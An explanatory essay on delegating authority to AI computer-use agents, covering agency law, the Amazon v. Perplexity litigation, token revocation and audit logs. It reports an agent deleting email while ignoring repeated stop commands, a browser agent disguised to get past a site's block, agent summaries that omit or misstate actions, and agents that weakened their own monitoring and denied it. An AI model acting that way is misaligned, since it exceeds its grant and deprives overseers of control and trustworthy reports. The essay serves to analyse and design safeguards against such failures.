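As a result, an act can bind a principal who never authorized it. Suppose a principal grants a niece authority over real property but privately tells her never to sell the lake house. She has no actual authority to sell it, but a buyer who doesn't know about that instruction can rely on the document. The principal's claim is then against the niece. The common law has a similar idea called apparent authority, which is the authority a third party may reasonably believe the principal has granted, based on the principal's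 own conduct. According to *Secretarial practice*, the Privy Council in *Bryant* also approved the principle that third parties may treat apparent authority as real, despite its strict rule on borrowing.

A representative can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The law firm KMTG describes a California case in which a daughter with a health-care power of attorney signed an arbitration agreement for her mother. The court explained that the principal must have caused the other side to believe the representative had authority, either intentionally or through carelessness.

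If the principal writes the restriction on the lake house into the power of attorney, a buyer who reads it knows that the niece can't sell the house. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt is like a restriction the principal tells the niece privately, because the website receiving the agent's clicks has no access to it. A limit in an access token is like a restriction written into the document, because the service can check it before acting.

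## Does the law treat software as a representative, and who answers for its acts?

If the niece sells the lake house against instructions, the principal can sue her for the loss. A computer-use agent can't be sued, because it isn't a person, and American common law doesn't treat it as a representative either. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, section 1.04, comment e, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a representative, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". When an agent books a flight, the law therefore tends to treat the booking as made by a person using a tool.

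### Contracts that no human has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, applies the same idea to contracts. It calls automated software an "electronic agent", but the official comments describe it as a tool of the person using it. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comments, a person's acts include those of their software. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts formed by software, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

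These rules suit a program that reorders stock when a shelf runs low, because its owner chose the product and quantity in advance. The drafters also anticipated software that could act autonomously and learn from experience, and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a hotel room for at most $150 a night, and the agent books a non-refundable one for $240. The hotel receives an ordinary booking from the user's account, paid for with the user's card, and doesn't know about the limit. The user is probably bound by the booking. If a human representative had made it, the hotel would have to rely on apparent authority. With software, the hotel may not need that argument, because the booking counts as the user's own act.

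Section 10 of the Act lets individuals undo some mistakes in automated transactions, but it probably wouldn't help here. It covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with the other side's program, and only if that program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. An agent's mistake isn't clearly the individual's own error, and most checkout pages show the total before the final click. The user would have a better case if the hotel knew or should have known that something was wrong, for instance because the price was absurd.

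When a human assistant deletes the wrong invoices, a court can ask how the assistant reasonably understood the instruction, which helps to divide the risk between people. The law has no such standard for an agent it treats as a tool. The user can try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent, but that claim would depend on the contract between them and on the law of negligence and defective products, not on any duty the agent owed.

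### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An agent in a signed-in browser also uses websites whose owners may object to it. The leading American case on this concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's machine and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents.

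The dispute centred on the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Amazon wanted such a string partly so that it could block the Assistant. An agent that identifies itself honestly may therefore be less useful to its user than one that doesn't, and the risk of being blocked could discourage developers from adopting tokens that name the agent.

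Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

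On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies during a case) against Perplexity. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had allowed. *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, in eWeek, reported that the order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there.

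This reasoning followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on different social networks. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages through their Facebook accounts, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had objected. It compared this to borrowing jewelry from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can hand over the key, but the bank can throw the borrower out and ban him if he arrives with a shotgun. He needs permission from both the friend and the bank to reach the box.

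Judge Chesney's injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, three judges of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. They found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission.

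The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person and described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The judges concluded that, by this definition, the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

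They relied heavily on how the data travels. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The browser then contacts Amazon again. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

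The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a lower court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than that, so neither case was a close match. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons.

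The court applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access, which they thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. The California claim also failed, because the state law likewise focuses on the person who gains access or causes it.

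The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen rather than Amazon. They added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct. Describing the Assistant as a tool doesn't settle much by itself, because a court still has to decide who used the tool to gain access. That could be Perplexity, since the statutory definition of "whoever" that the judges cited includes companies. The facts about whose machine contacted Amazon therefore seem to have mattered more than the Assistant's legal status.

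If that's right, the same purchase may have different legal consequences depending on where the agent runs. A remote browser, like the one in ChatGPT's agent mode, contacts the shop from the provider's data centre. Cooley warns that agents which don't go through the user's computer carry more risk for their developers. Running an agent in the cloud may be the safest option for security, but it gives the provider a weaker defence under this ruling. The court left open whether greater autonomy might also change the answer.

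In other cases too, it may be hard to predict whether an act will count as the user's or the provider's. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers operated the software while RMG helped, for example by passing their requests through many internet addresses. He expects courts to examine closely what providers do for their users, and to hold a provider responsible if it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

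### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant on Amazon's site, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. They were reviewing a preliminary injunction, so they assessed only Amazon's chances of winning, and the trial court could reach a different result on fuller evidence.

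In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service for users. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ Labs to show how much such terms can matter. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the CFAA because hiQ was collecting information that anyone could see. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

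On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider the August ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter if it changes the court's account of how Comet works. If Perplexity's servers turned out to have contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

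Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage that Muse can use without reading them.

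### The user's permission and the site's

A customer who asks an agent to buy batteries on Amazon has authorized the purchase, so the agent stays within its authority by making it. But Amazon hasn't agreed to deal with the agent, and the customer may be breaking its conditions of use. A shop that welcomes agents can also accept an order the user never wanted. The user's permission and the shop's can't replace each other, just as the friend's key and the bank's consent were separate in *Power Ventures*.

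The Ninth Circuit's ruling makes the user more likely to bear the consequences when the site hasn't given permission. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is also the obvious person to hold to its terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users too. The judges' concern about criminal liability suggests they would resist this, but the question wasn't before them. An ordinary customer seems much more likely to face a blocked session or a closed account than a lawsuit.

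Goldman sees problems whichever way the law develops. If websites can exclude agents through their terms, people may break contracts without realizing it unless they check the rules of every site they visit. But Amazon clearly said it didn't want these agents, and site operators need some power to exclude software, if only to fend off attacks. He expects operators to claim more of that power than they need.

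The CFAA ruling makes it harder for a website to use hacking law against an AI agent's provider, but it doesn't give the user a right to have the website accept the agent. A representative with a power of attorney is in a stronger position, because a court can order a bank to honour a valid one.

### Borrowing from agency law anyway

Even if software can't be a representative, the law of representatives may still help people design and regulate it. Legal scholars disagree about how much it helps.

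Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law to identify what can go wrong. An agent may have information that its user lacks, may have to use discretion, and may serve someone else's interests. The traditional remedies are to reward a human representative for good work, monitor them and sue them, but Kolt warns that these may fail with software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no person could match. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability for what they do.

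Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that software may be easier to control than people, because programs usually have to interact through defined interfaces, which can refuse a request or require confirmation. They use agency law as a guide to how an agent should behave towards its user, for example by giving the user a chance to prevent or correct an action. They oppose legal personhood for agents and want humans to remain responsible.

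Kolt's doubts seem to apply most strongly to computer-use agents. Desai and Riedl's argument works well for a payment service that checks each request against a token, but is much weaker for a signed-in browser, where the website has no separate interface at which to stop the agent.

Cheong and co-authors also warn that users will assume a loyalty that nobody owes them. The word "agent" encourages this, since a human agent normally has to put the principal first. Suppose a shopping agent favours products from companies that pay its provider a commission. A human representative who did that secretly would breach the duty of loyalty. The software owes no such duty, and its provider may not either, unless a contract or some other law creates one. Amazon raised a version of this concern when it argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product for the customer. Amazon's commercial reasons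 for objecting don't refute the concern, and neither does the court's view that customers accept this risk when they choose a tool.

### A power of attorney for software

Vattaparambil Sudarsan, Schelén and Bodin proposed a digital power of attorney for connected devices in *Multilevel Subgranting by Power of Attorney and OAuth Authorization Server in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023). The owner signs a grant that lets a device act for them for a limited time, even while they are offline, and the device can pass authority on to others. South and colleagues' delegation token is a similar signed grant for AI agents.

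Such a credential could also copy the list of acts that a principal must name expressly. Ticking "email" might let an agent read, sort and draft messages, but the user would have to sign separately to let it delete messages permanently, and again to let it forward them to strangers. The services that receive the credential could then enforce those limits. This would solve the hotel booking problem, because a hotel that had received a credential with a $150 limit could hardly claim to have relied on a higher one.

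But a power of attorney works partly because the person who holds it usually has a house, savings or wages to cover a loss they have to make good. An AI agent owns nothing, so the money has to come from the user, the provider or an insurer. A credential that identifies only the agent doesn't establish which of them must pay. It would be more useful if it also named a company that accepted liability up to a stated amount.

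The prospect of being sued or prosecuted also keeps many representatives honest, even when nobody is watching. A developer can train a model to act as though it cared about such consequences, but the model has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. Its provider can be sued, so liability may still improve an agent's behaviour by influencing how the provider trains and safeguards it.

An agent also cannot give a legally recognized assurance, as a representative does when certifying a power under penalty of perjury. If a bank asks an agent whether its user has withdrawn a grant of authority, the agent can answer no, but nobody has sworn to that answer. The bank would do better to check with the server that issued the credential, or to get the certification from the user or the provider.

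The analogy is weakest on scale. Most representatives act for one relative or a few clients, and each uses their own judgement. A provider may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, which are likely to share its faults. In AuthorizationBench, the same agents seemed to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, so a misreading that would cost one principal a few hundred dollars could recur in thousands of accounts before anyone noticed. Copies also complicate the rule that a representative can't delegate without express permission, because it isn't obvious whether a subagent running the same model counts as a separate holder of the authority. A credential would have to define this, for instance by limiting how many copies can use it at once and how much they can spend in total.

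## How can a grant be taken back while the agent is working?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher and director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini, to go through her email and suggest messages to archive or delete. Willison reproduces her posts about what happened. She had also told the agent "don't action until I tell you to". This setup had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent's program had to compact its context, replacing older text with a shorter version to make room. The compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages.

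Yue tried to use her phone to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued to issue commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that she later told the agent it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine. The agent apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again. The next compaction could drop that promise too, unless the program saved it somewhere compaction wouldn't remove it.

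### Telling, stopping and cancelling

A message such as "stop" only adds text for the model to read. It works if the program delivers it before the next action and the model follows it. Yue's messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on. Yan concludes from the case that an instruction isn't necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may step in too late.

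Killing the process stops the agent on that machine regardless of what the model outputs, because the operating system ends the program that carries out the model's proposals. But the agent's authority remains. Yue's agent reached Gmail through a command-line tool called gog, and such tools normally store a credential on the computer. If gog did, the credential still worked after she killed the processes, and restarting the agent would have restored its access to the mailbox.

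When a user cancels an agent's authority at the service, the agent may keep running and sending requests, but the service refuses them. The user doesn't need to be near the machine to do this. Google's account settings list the apps that have access to an account and let the user remove them, so Yue might have been able to use her phone to cut off the agent's access. That wouldn't have worked on an agent clicking in her signed-in browser, because such an agent isn't listed as an app.

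If the machine is within reach, killing the process is usually the fastest way to limit the damage. The user should then cancel the agent's authority before restarting anything.

### A switch in front of the mailbox

Revoking access looks especially hard in capability systems, because a program that has a capability can use it without requesting permission. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, considers a program A that has given program B access to an object and now trusts B less. Giving B a weaker capability doesn't help, because B can keep the old one. A could search B's memory for copies, but B may move them during the search or have already passed some to other programs.

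A list of programs to cut off doesn't work either. Suppose program D has received one copy from B and another from C, which A still trusts. D should lose the copy from B and keep the one from C, but a list can only take away both copies or neither.

The remedy is an intermediary that A can switch off, which Redell calls a "caretaker". Miller and Shapiro give a version in code, which in simplified form looks like this for a mailbox:

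```
target = mailbox

forward(request):
    if target is empty: refuse
    else: pass the request to target

revoke():
    target = empty
```

B can use only the caretaker's "forward" function, and A keeps "revoke". If B passes its access to D, D's requests go through the same caretaker, so A can cut off both B and D with one command. If A gives C a separate caretaker, any access D received from C continues to work after B is cut off.

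Redell's main objection was that every request needs an extra call, which could take much longer than reading the data. This delay matters little for an agent that waits seconds for a model to choose each action. A more serious weakness today is that the object may offer a way around the caretaker. Miller and Shapiro note that their version relies on the object never giving its users direct access to itself. A file service that answers a request with a permanent download link would break that condition, because the link would still work after A had called "revoke".

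An agent's tools can use the same design. For example, MiniScope already sits between the agent and the real credentials, so it could refuse every call as soon as the user withdraws the grant. The program that turns a model's proposals into clicks is also a kind of caretaker for the mouse and keyboard. It can stop the agent completely only if the agent has no other way to act, such as a command line.

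### Cancelling a token

With OAuth, a program often has a refresh token as well as an access token. The refresh token lasts longer, and the program uses it to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Anyone who wants to cut off an agent has to cancel both.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure. The agent's program sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a server revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant if it can. When it revokes an access token, it may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's program can then use that to get a new access token.

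The server returns the same success code whether it has just cancelled a token or the token was never valid. A program that sends the wrong token by mistake therefore gets no warning that the one it meant to cancel still works.

This procedure also relies on the agent's program to make the request, which is a drawback if that program is misbehaving. The user can usually revoke the grant at the service instead. For organizations, Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes letting a security tool or an outside sign-in provider ask the authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again.

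Even after a grant is revoked, the service that receives the agent's requests needs a way to detect the change. Many access tokens are self-contained, so a service can quickly check the signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued them. This also makes the tokens hard to cancel. As API Evangelist (2026) puts it, "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild". If the service checks nothing else, the token works until it expires, even if the user's account has been closed.

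One solution is for the service to check the token with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how the service sends the token to that server and gets back a short record. The most important field in the record is "active", which is true only if the token is currently valid. The service may store and reuse (cache) the answer to save time. If the user revokes the token just after the service has cached a "true", the agent can keep using it until the service checks again. Richer leaves the length of that gap to each system's designers and says that highly sensitive services can turn caching off.

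Services can also notify each other of access changes through the Shared Signals Framework from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in. A company's sign-in provider can send its mail, calendar and payroll services a signed notice that a user's session has ended or a password has changed, and each service determines its own response. The connection must be set up beforehand, and a notice can arrive late. Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partner organizations learn of a revocation among the unresolved problems of agent identity.

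They also suggest treating suspension and retirement as separate states. A user who notices strange behaviour could suspend an agent at once, investigate, and then restore its authority or retire it permanently. Users may act sooner if a false alarm doesn't mean setting up the agent again.

### How much can the agent do in the meantime?

The number of calls an agent can still make after a revocation is at most

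calls = calls per minute × minutes until the service learns of it

Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a minute and the user has also cancelled its refresh token, so that it can't renew its access.

| How the service checks the token | Longest delay | Calls still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | 600 |
| Self-contained token, 5 minutes left | 5 minutes | 50 |
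| Introspection, answers cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Introspection, no caching | None | 0 |

These are upper limits. If tokens last five minutes and the user revokes the grant at a random moment, the current token has two and a half minutes left on average, which is enough for 25 calls. The last row also assumes that the authorization server adds no delay. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that a revocation may reach some servers before others.

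A call can do more than one thing, so 50 calls may still do a lot. One command in Yue's screenshot searched for up to 20 messages at a time. If each call deleted 20 messages, 50 calls would delete 1,000 and 600 would delete 12,000. An hourly limit on deletions would help, and it would apply even before the user noticed a problem.

That earlier period can matter more than the technical delay. Yue spent at least three minutes sending messages, long enough for 30 calls at 10 calls a minute. Shortening a token's life from five minutes to one would prevent at most 40 calls, and it would not help a user who is asleep.

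Shorter delays also require more requests to the authorization server. Five-minute tokens need renewing 12 times an hour, and introspection without caching adds a request for every call the agent makes. That seems reasonable for payments and permanent deletion, but probably excessive for reading a public calendar.

### Closing the tab doesn't end the session

When a user closes a tab, the cookie stays in the browser and the session stays open on the website's server, so the agent can open a new tab and continue. Quitting the browser may not end the session either, because many sites use cookies that last for weeks.

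Signing out is better. The site should then cancel the session on its server as well as delete the cookie. If it only deletes the cookie, anyone who copied the cookie can still use it. Many large services also let users sign out on all devices, which is useful if the agent has been working in a remote browser or the user isn't sure where the agent is signed in.

The agent may be able to sign in again if the browser fills in saved passwords, so the user should lock the password manager or change the password. A new password often ends other sessions, but it doesn't always cancel the tokens of connected apps, and cancelling a token doesn't sign out a browser. If the agent uses both a mail connector and a signed-in mail page, the user has to cancel the connector's token and end the browser session.

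If the agent shares the user's browser profile, signing out to stop it also interrupts the user's own work, so the user may hesitate when the agent needs to be stopped. With a separate profile, the user can end the agent's sessions and keep their own. The restricted browser sessions that Google's engineers have proposed would let the user stop the agent without signing out.

### What revocation doesn't reach

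An agent may already have passed some of its work to other agents. If they all use the same caretaker, one command stops them. One command can also stop agents that use macaroons, because every restricted copy carries the identifier of the original, and the service can refuse that identifier. The token exchange standard treats each exchange as a single event and lets each system decide whether cancelling the original token also cancels the new one. A subagent could therefore keep working after the user has cut off the agent that started it. Surapani and colleagues consider revocation across several such steps an open problem.

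Revoking access also can't take back information the agent has already obtained. If an agent has copied a contract into a note, a message or another agent's context, cancelling its access to the contract doesn't delete those copies.

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget. Willison noted that when Anthropic introduced recurring tasks in Cowork in February 2026, a task that came due while the app was closed or the computer was asleep ran automatically once the user opened the app or woke the computer. Quitting the app therefore only postponed the task, and the user had to delete the schedule to cancel it. An agent may also leave changes in the service itself. If it has created a mailbox rule that forwards every invoice to another address, the mail service will keep applying that rule even after the agent is stopped and its token revoked.

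After a serious incident, the user needs to cancel the agent's access and also check for new forwarding rules, shared links, connected apps and scheduled tasks.

Sometimes nobody remembers to revoke a grant. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization decay for authority that was once appropriate but no longer is, for example because the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions. A token's expiry time only partly solves this, since a four-minute task may have a token that lasts an hour. They suggest limiting authority by task as well as by time, so that it ends when the task does or after a set number of uses.

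### Delaying and undoing

Cancelling an agent's authority doesn't undo what it has already done, but some systems make its actions reversible or postpone them. Yue's agent seems to have been moving messages to the trash, where Gmail keeps them for 30 days. That gives a user far more time to recover them than any token setting could, as long as the agent isn't also allowed to empty the trash.

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole desktop. Their system, TClone, gives the agent a copy of the user's workspace, including open windows and running programs, while the user can keep using the original. If the agent makes mistakes, the user can discard the copy or return it to an earlier version. If the agent does well, the system merges the changed files into the user's workspace, and a person can review conflicts and sensitive files first. TClone created copies up to 4.9 times as fast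 as a virtual machine system, which matters because an agent may need a new restore point before each risky step.

TClone can't take back emails or payments, but it closes connections to outside services when it makes a copy. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the agent's network access or delaying its outgoing actions at that point.

A held action is only useful if the delay is long enough for someone to notice and respond. Gmail lets users take back a message for up to 30 seconds, which suits a person who spots a typo right after clicking "Send". A 30-second delay would not have helped Yue, who spent three minutes trying to stop her agent. Ten minutes might be enough for a user who is watching, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight would need a delay lasting until morning.

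The queue must check the agent's authority when the agent submits an action and again when releasing it. Without the second check, a payment queued at 6:00 would still go out at 6:10, even if the user revoked the grant at 6:05.

Delay has drawbacks, because a shop may sell out or a reply to an urgent message may come too late. Delay makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse and seldom urgent, such as permanent deletions and payments to new recipients. Once any other action has taken effect, the user can only try to repair the harm, by asking for a refund or sending a correction.

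### Who has heard of the revocation?

A principal can normally revoke a power of attorney at any time without giving a reason, as long as they have the mental capacity. The main exception is a power that secures the representative's own interest, such as a lender's right to sell the principal's property if a debt goes unpaid. Under section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a power also ends when the principal dies, when its purpose is accomplished, or on any end date in the document.

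Signing a new power of attorney doesn't revoke an earlier one unless its terms do so. A principal who signs a limited power to replace a general one may therefore leave both in force. Similarly, giving an agent a narrower access token doesn't cancel the broad one it already has.

Revocation also doesn't take effect against everyone immediately. Section 110 protects a representative or third party who acts in good faith without actual knowledge that the power has ended, and the act still binds the principal. Suppose a principal phones a niece on Monday to revoke her authority, and on Wednesday the niece sells the principal's lake house to a buyer who has seen only the original document. The principal can sue the niece, who knew she had no authority, but the buyer can generally keep the house. If the principal had revoked the authority by a letter that hadn't reached the niece by Wednesday,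 she would be protected too.

The common law reaches a similar result through apparent authority. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a representative whose actual authority has ended keeps apparent authority for as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the representative still has the power to act. Article 2005 of the French Civil Code likewise protects third parties if the principal has told only the representative about the revocation. Lawyers therefore advise principals to notify banks and others who have dealt with the representative, and to get back any copies of the document.

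A valid revocation takes effect in practice only when the party relying on the grant gets newer information. If a service cached "active" at 8:59 and keeps answers for five minutes, a call can still go through at 9:03 even though the user revoked the token at 9:00. Similarly, a bank can still rely on the old copy of a power of attorney in its files until it receives notice of the revocation, just as the service relies on its cached answer until it expires.

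A cached answer expires by itself, but a bank that isn't told of the revocation may go on accepting the old power of attorney for years. The principal can limit this by putting an early end date in the power of attorney, which works like a short token lifetime. The drawback is also similar, because the principal has to sign a new document each time the old one expires and can't do so after losing capacity.

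The law also usually puts any loss during the gap on the principal, who can try to recover it from a representative who knew of the revocation. OAuth's standards explain how to shorten the gap but don't settle who bears the loss when a transfer goes through on a cancelled token. That depends on the service's contract and the law that applies to the payment.

Even after the principal tells the bank, the agent may still be able to withdraw money for a while. Under section 119 of the Uniform Act, an organization counts as not knowing about a revocation if the employee handling the transaction doesn't know. A notice that reaches head office on Tuesday may therefore not protect the principal from a withdrawal at a branch on Wednesday. Similarly, a revocation may reach one of a service's servers before the others.

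## How can anyone tell afterwards what the agent was allowed to do and did?

When a payment goes out around the time a user revokes an agent's authority, someone has to work out whether the agent was still allowed to make it. Similar questions arise when a user finds something they don't remember approving, such as a $240 hotel room booked by an agent with a $150 limit. An audit trail is a record that lets other people answer these questions. It has to show what authority the agent had at the time, what happened, who or what did it, and why.

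| What an audit must establish | In the hotel case | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The grant in force | At most $150 a night, not yet revoked | A signed grant, or saved instructions and settings |
| The action | One room booked for $240 | The hotel's records, a screenshot of the checkout page |
| The actor | The agent, not the user or someone else at the computer | A separate account or token for the agent |
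| The reason | A misread price, or text planted on the page | The instructions and pages the model was working from |

The reason matters because it affects the remedy. A clearer instruction might prevent another misreading but wouldn't stop a prompt injection.

### Whose click was it?

If an agent books a hotel room in the user's signed-in browser, the hotel's log contains the user's account, the time and probably the user's home internet address, just as it would if the user had made the booking. Users therefore can't use the log to show that the agent made a booking, and they can falsely blame the agent for one they regret.

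Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. The credential is valid and every check passes, but nothing connects the action to a task that a person authorized. They cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. The 28% excludes organizations that could do so in most of their systems but not all.

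One remedy is to give each agent its own account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview, off by default, that does this. Programs that the Copilot Actions agent uses then run under the agent's account instead of the user's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says administrators can use ordinary event-log tools to follow what the agent does. But the separate account distinguishes the agent from the user only on the computer. If the agent signs in to the hotel's site with the user's password, the hotel still records the agent's actions as the user's.

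Microsoft recommended in July 2026 that organizations give every agent a dedicated identity, a documented purpose and a named owner. The identity should stay the same from task to task, while any extra permissions expire. If several agents share a credential, nobody can tell from the log which one acted. Ibrahim and Li also argue that agents should have their own identities and not impersonate users.

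Separate identities for agents take work to create, review and retire. A website that can recognize an agent can also block it, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's agent.

The agent's identity also doesn't show whom it was working for. A delegation record, such as OAuth's "act" field, names both the agent and whoever it was acting for. The signed token that South and colleagues propose also states the agent's permissions, so a hotel that kept the token could show which agent made the booking, for whom and within what limits. If the agent passes the job to a subagent, some designs have each agent add a signed entry, but the chain of entries is incomplete if any agent doesn't add one.

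Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature can't prove the user intended a particular result, and that more cryptography wouldn't help. If the user signed "book a hotel near the conference", the signature doesn't show whether $240 was acceptable, though a signed price limit would.

### The agent's own report

The easiest record to read is the summary an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with automatic logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A model asked to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

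These omissions don't show that the agents were hiding anything, since a summary should leave things out. But the omissions were about as large in sessions that later needed human correction as in the rest, so users couldn't take a fuller summary as a sign that a session had gone well. The summaries also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. Summaries may therefore mislead users in the very sessions where the agent did something unexpected.

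Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried using a model to judge whether the claims in the summaries were true. A person checked 99 claims and found that the log did not support 63 of them, but the model accepted 37 of those 63. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often the summaries were false. The result is also a reason to be cautious about letting one model audit another.

An agent's account of what it did can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened safety monitoring and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

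### Logs the agent can't rewrite

A log is better evidence if the agent doesn't write it. The program that carries out the model's proposed actions can record each one as it happens and send the record to a machine the agent can't change. If the log is an ordinary file in the user's account, an agent with access to that account may be able to edit or delete it.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems use a cryptographic hash function, but simple arithmetic shows the idea. Suppose an agent makes three payments, and the log calculates each fingerprint f from the payment and the previous fingerprint, starting from 0:

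f = remainder of (3 × previous f + payment) ÷ 97

| Entry | Payment | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 is changed to $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 for a train | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | $240 for a hotel | 69 | 76 |
| 3 | $15 for lunch | 28 | 49 |

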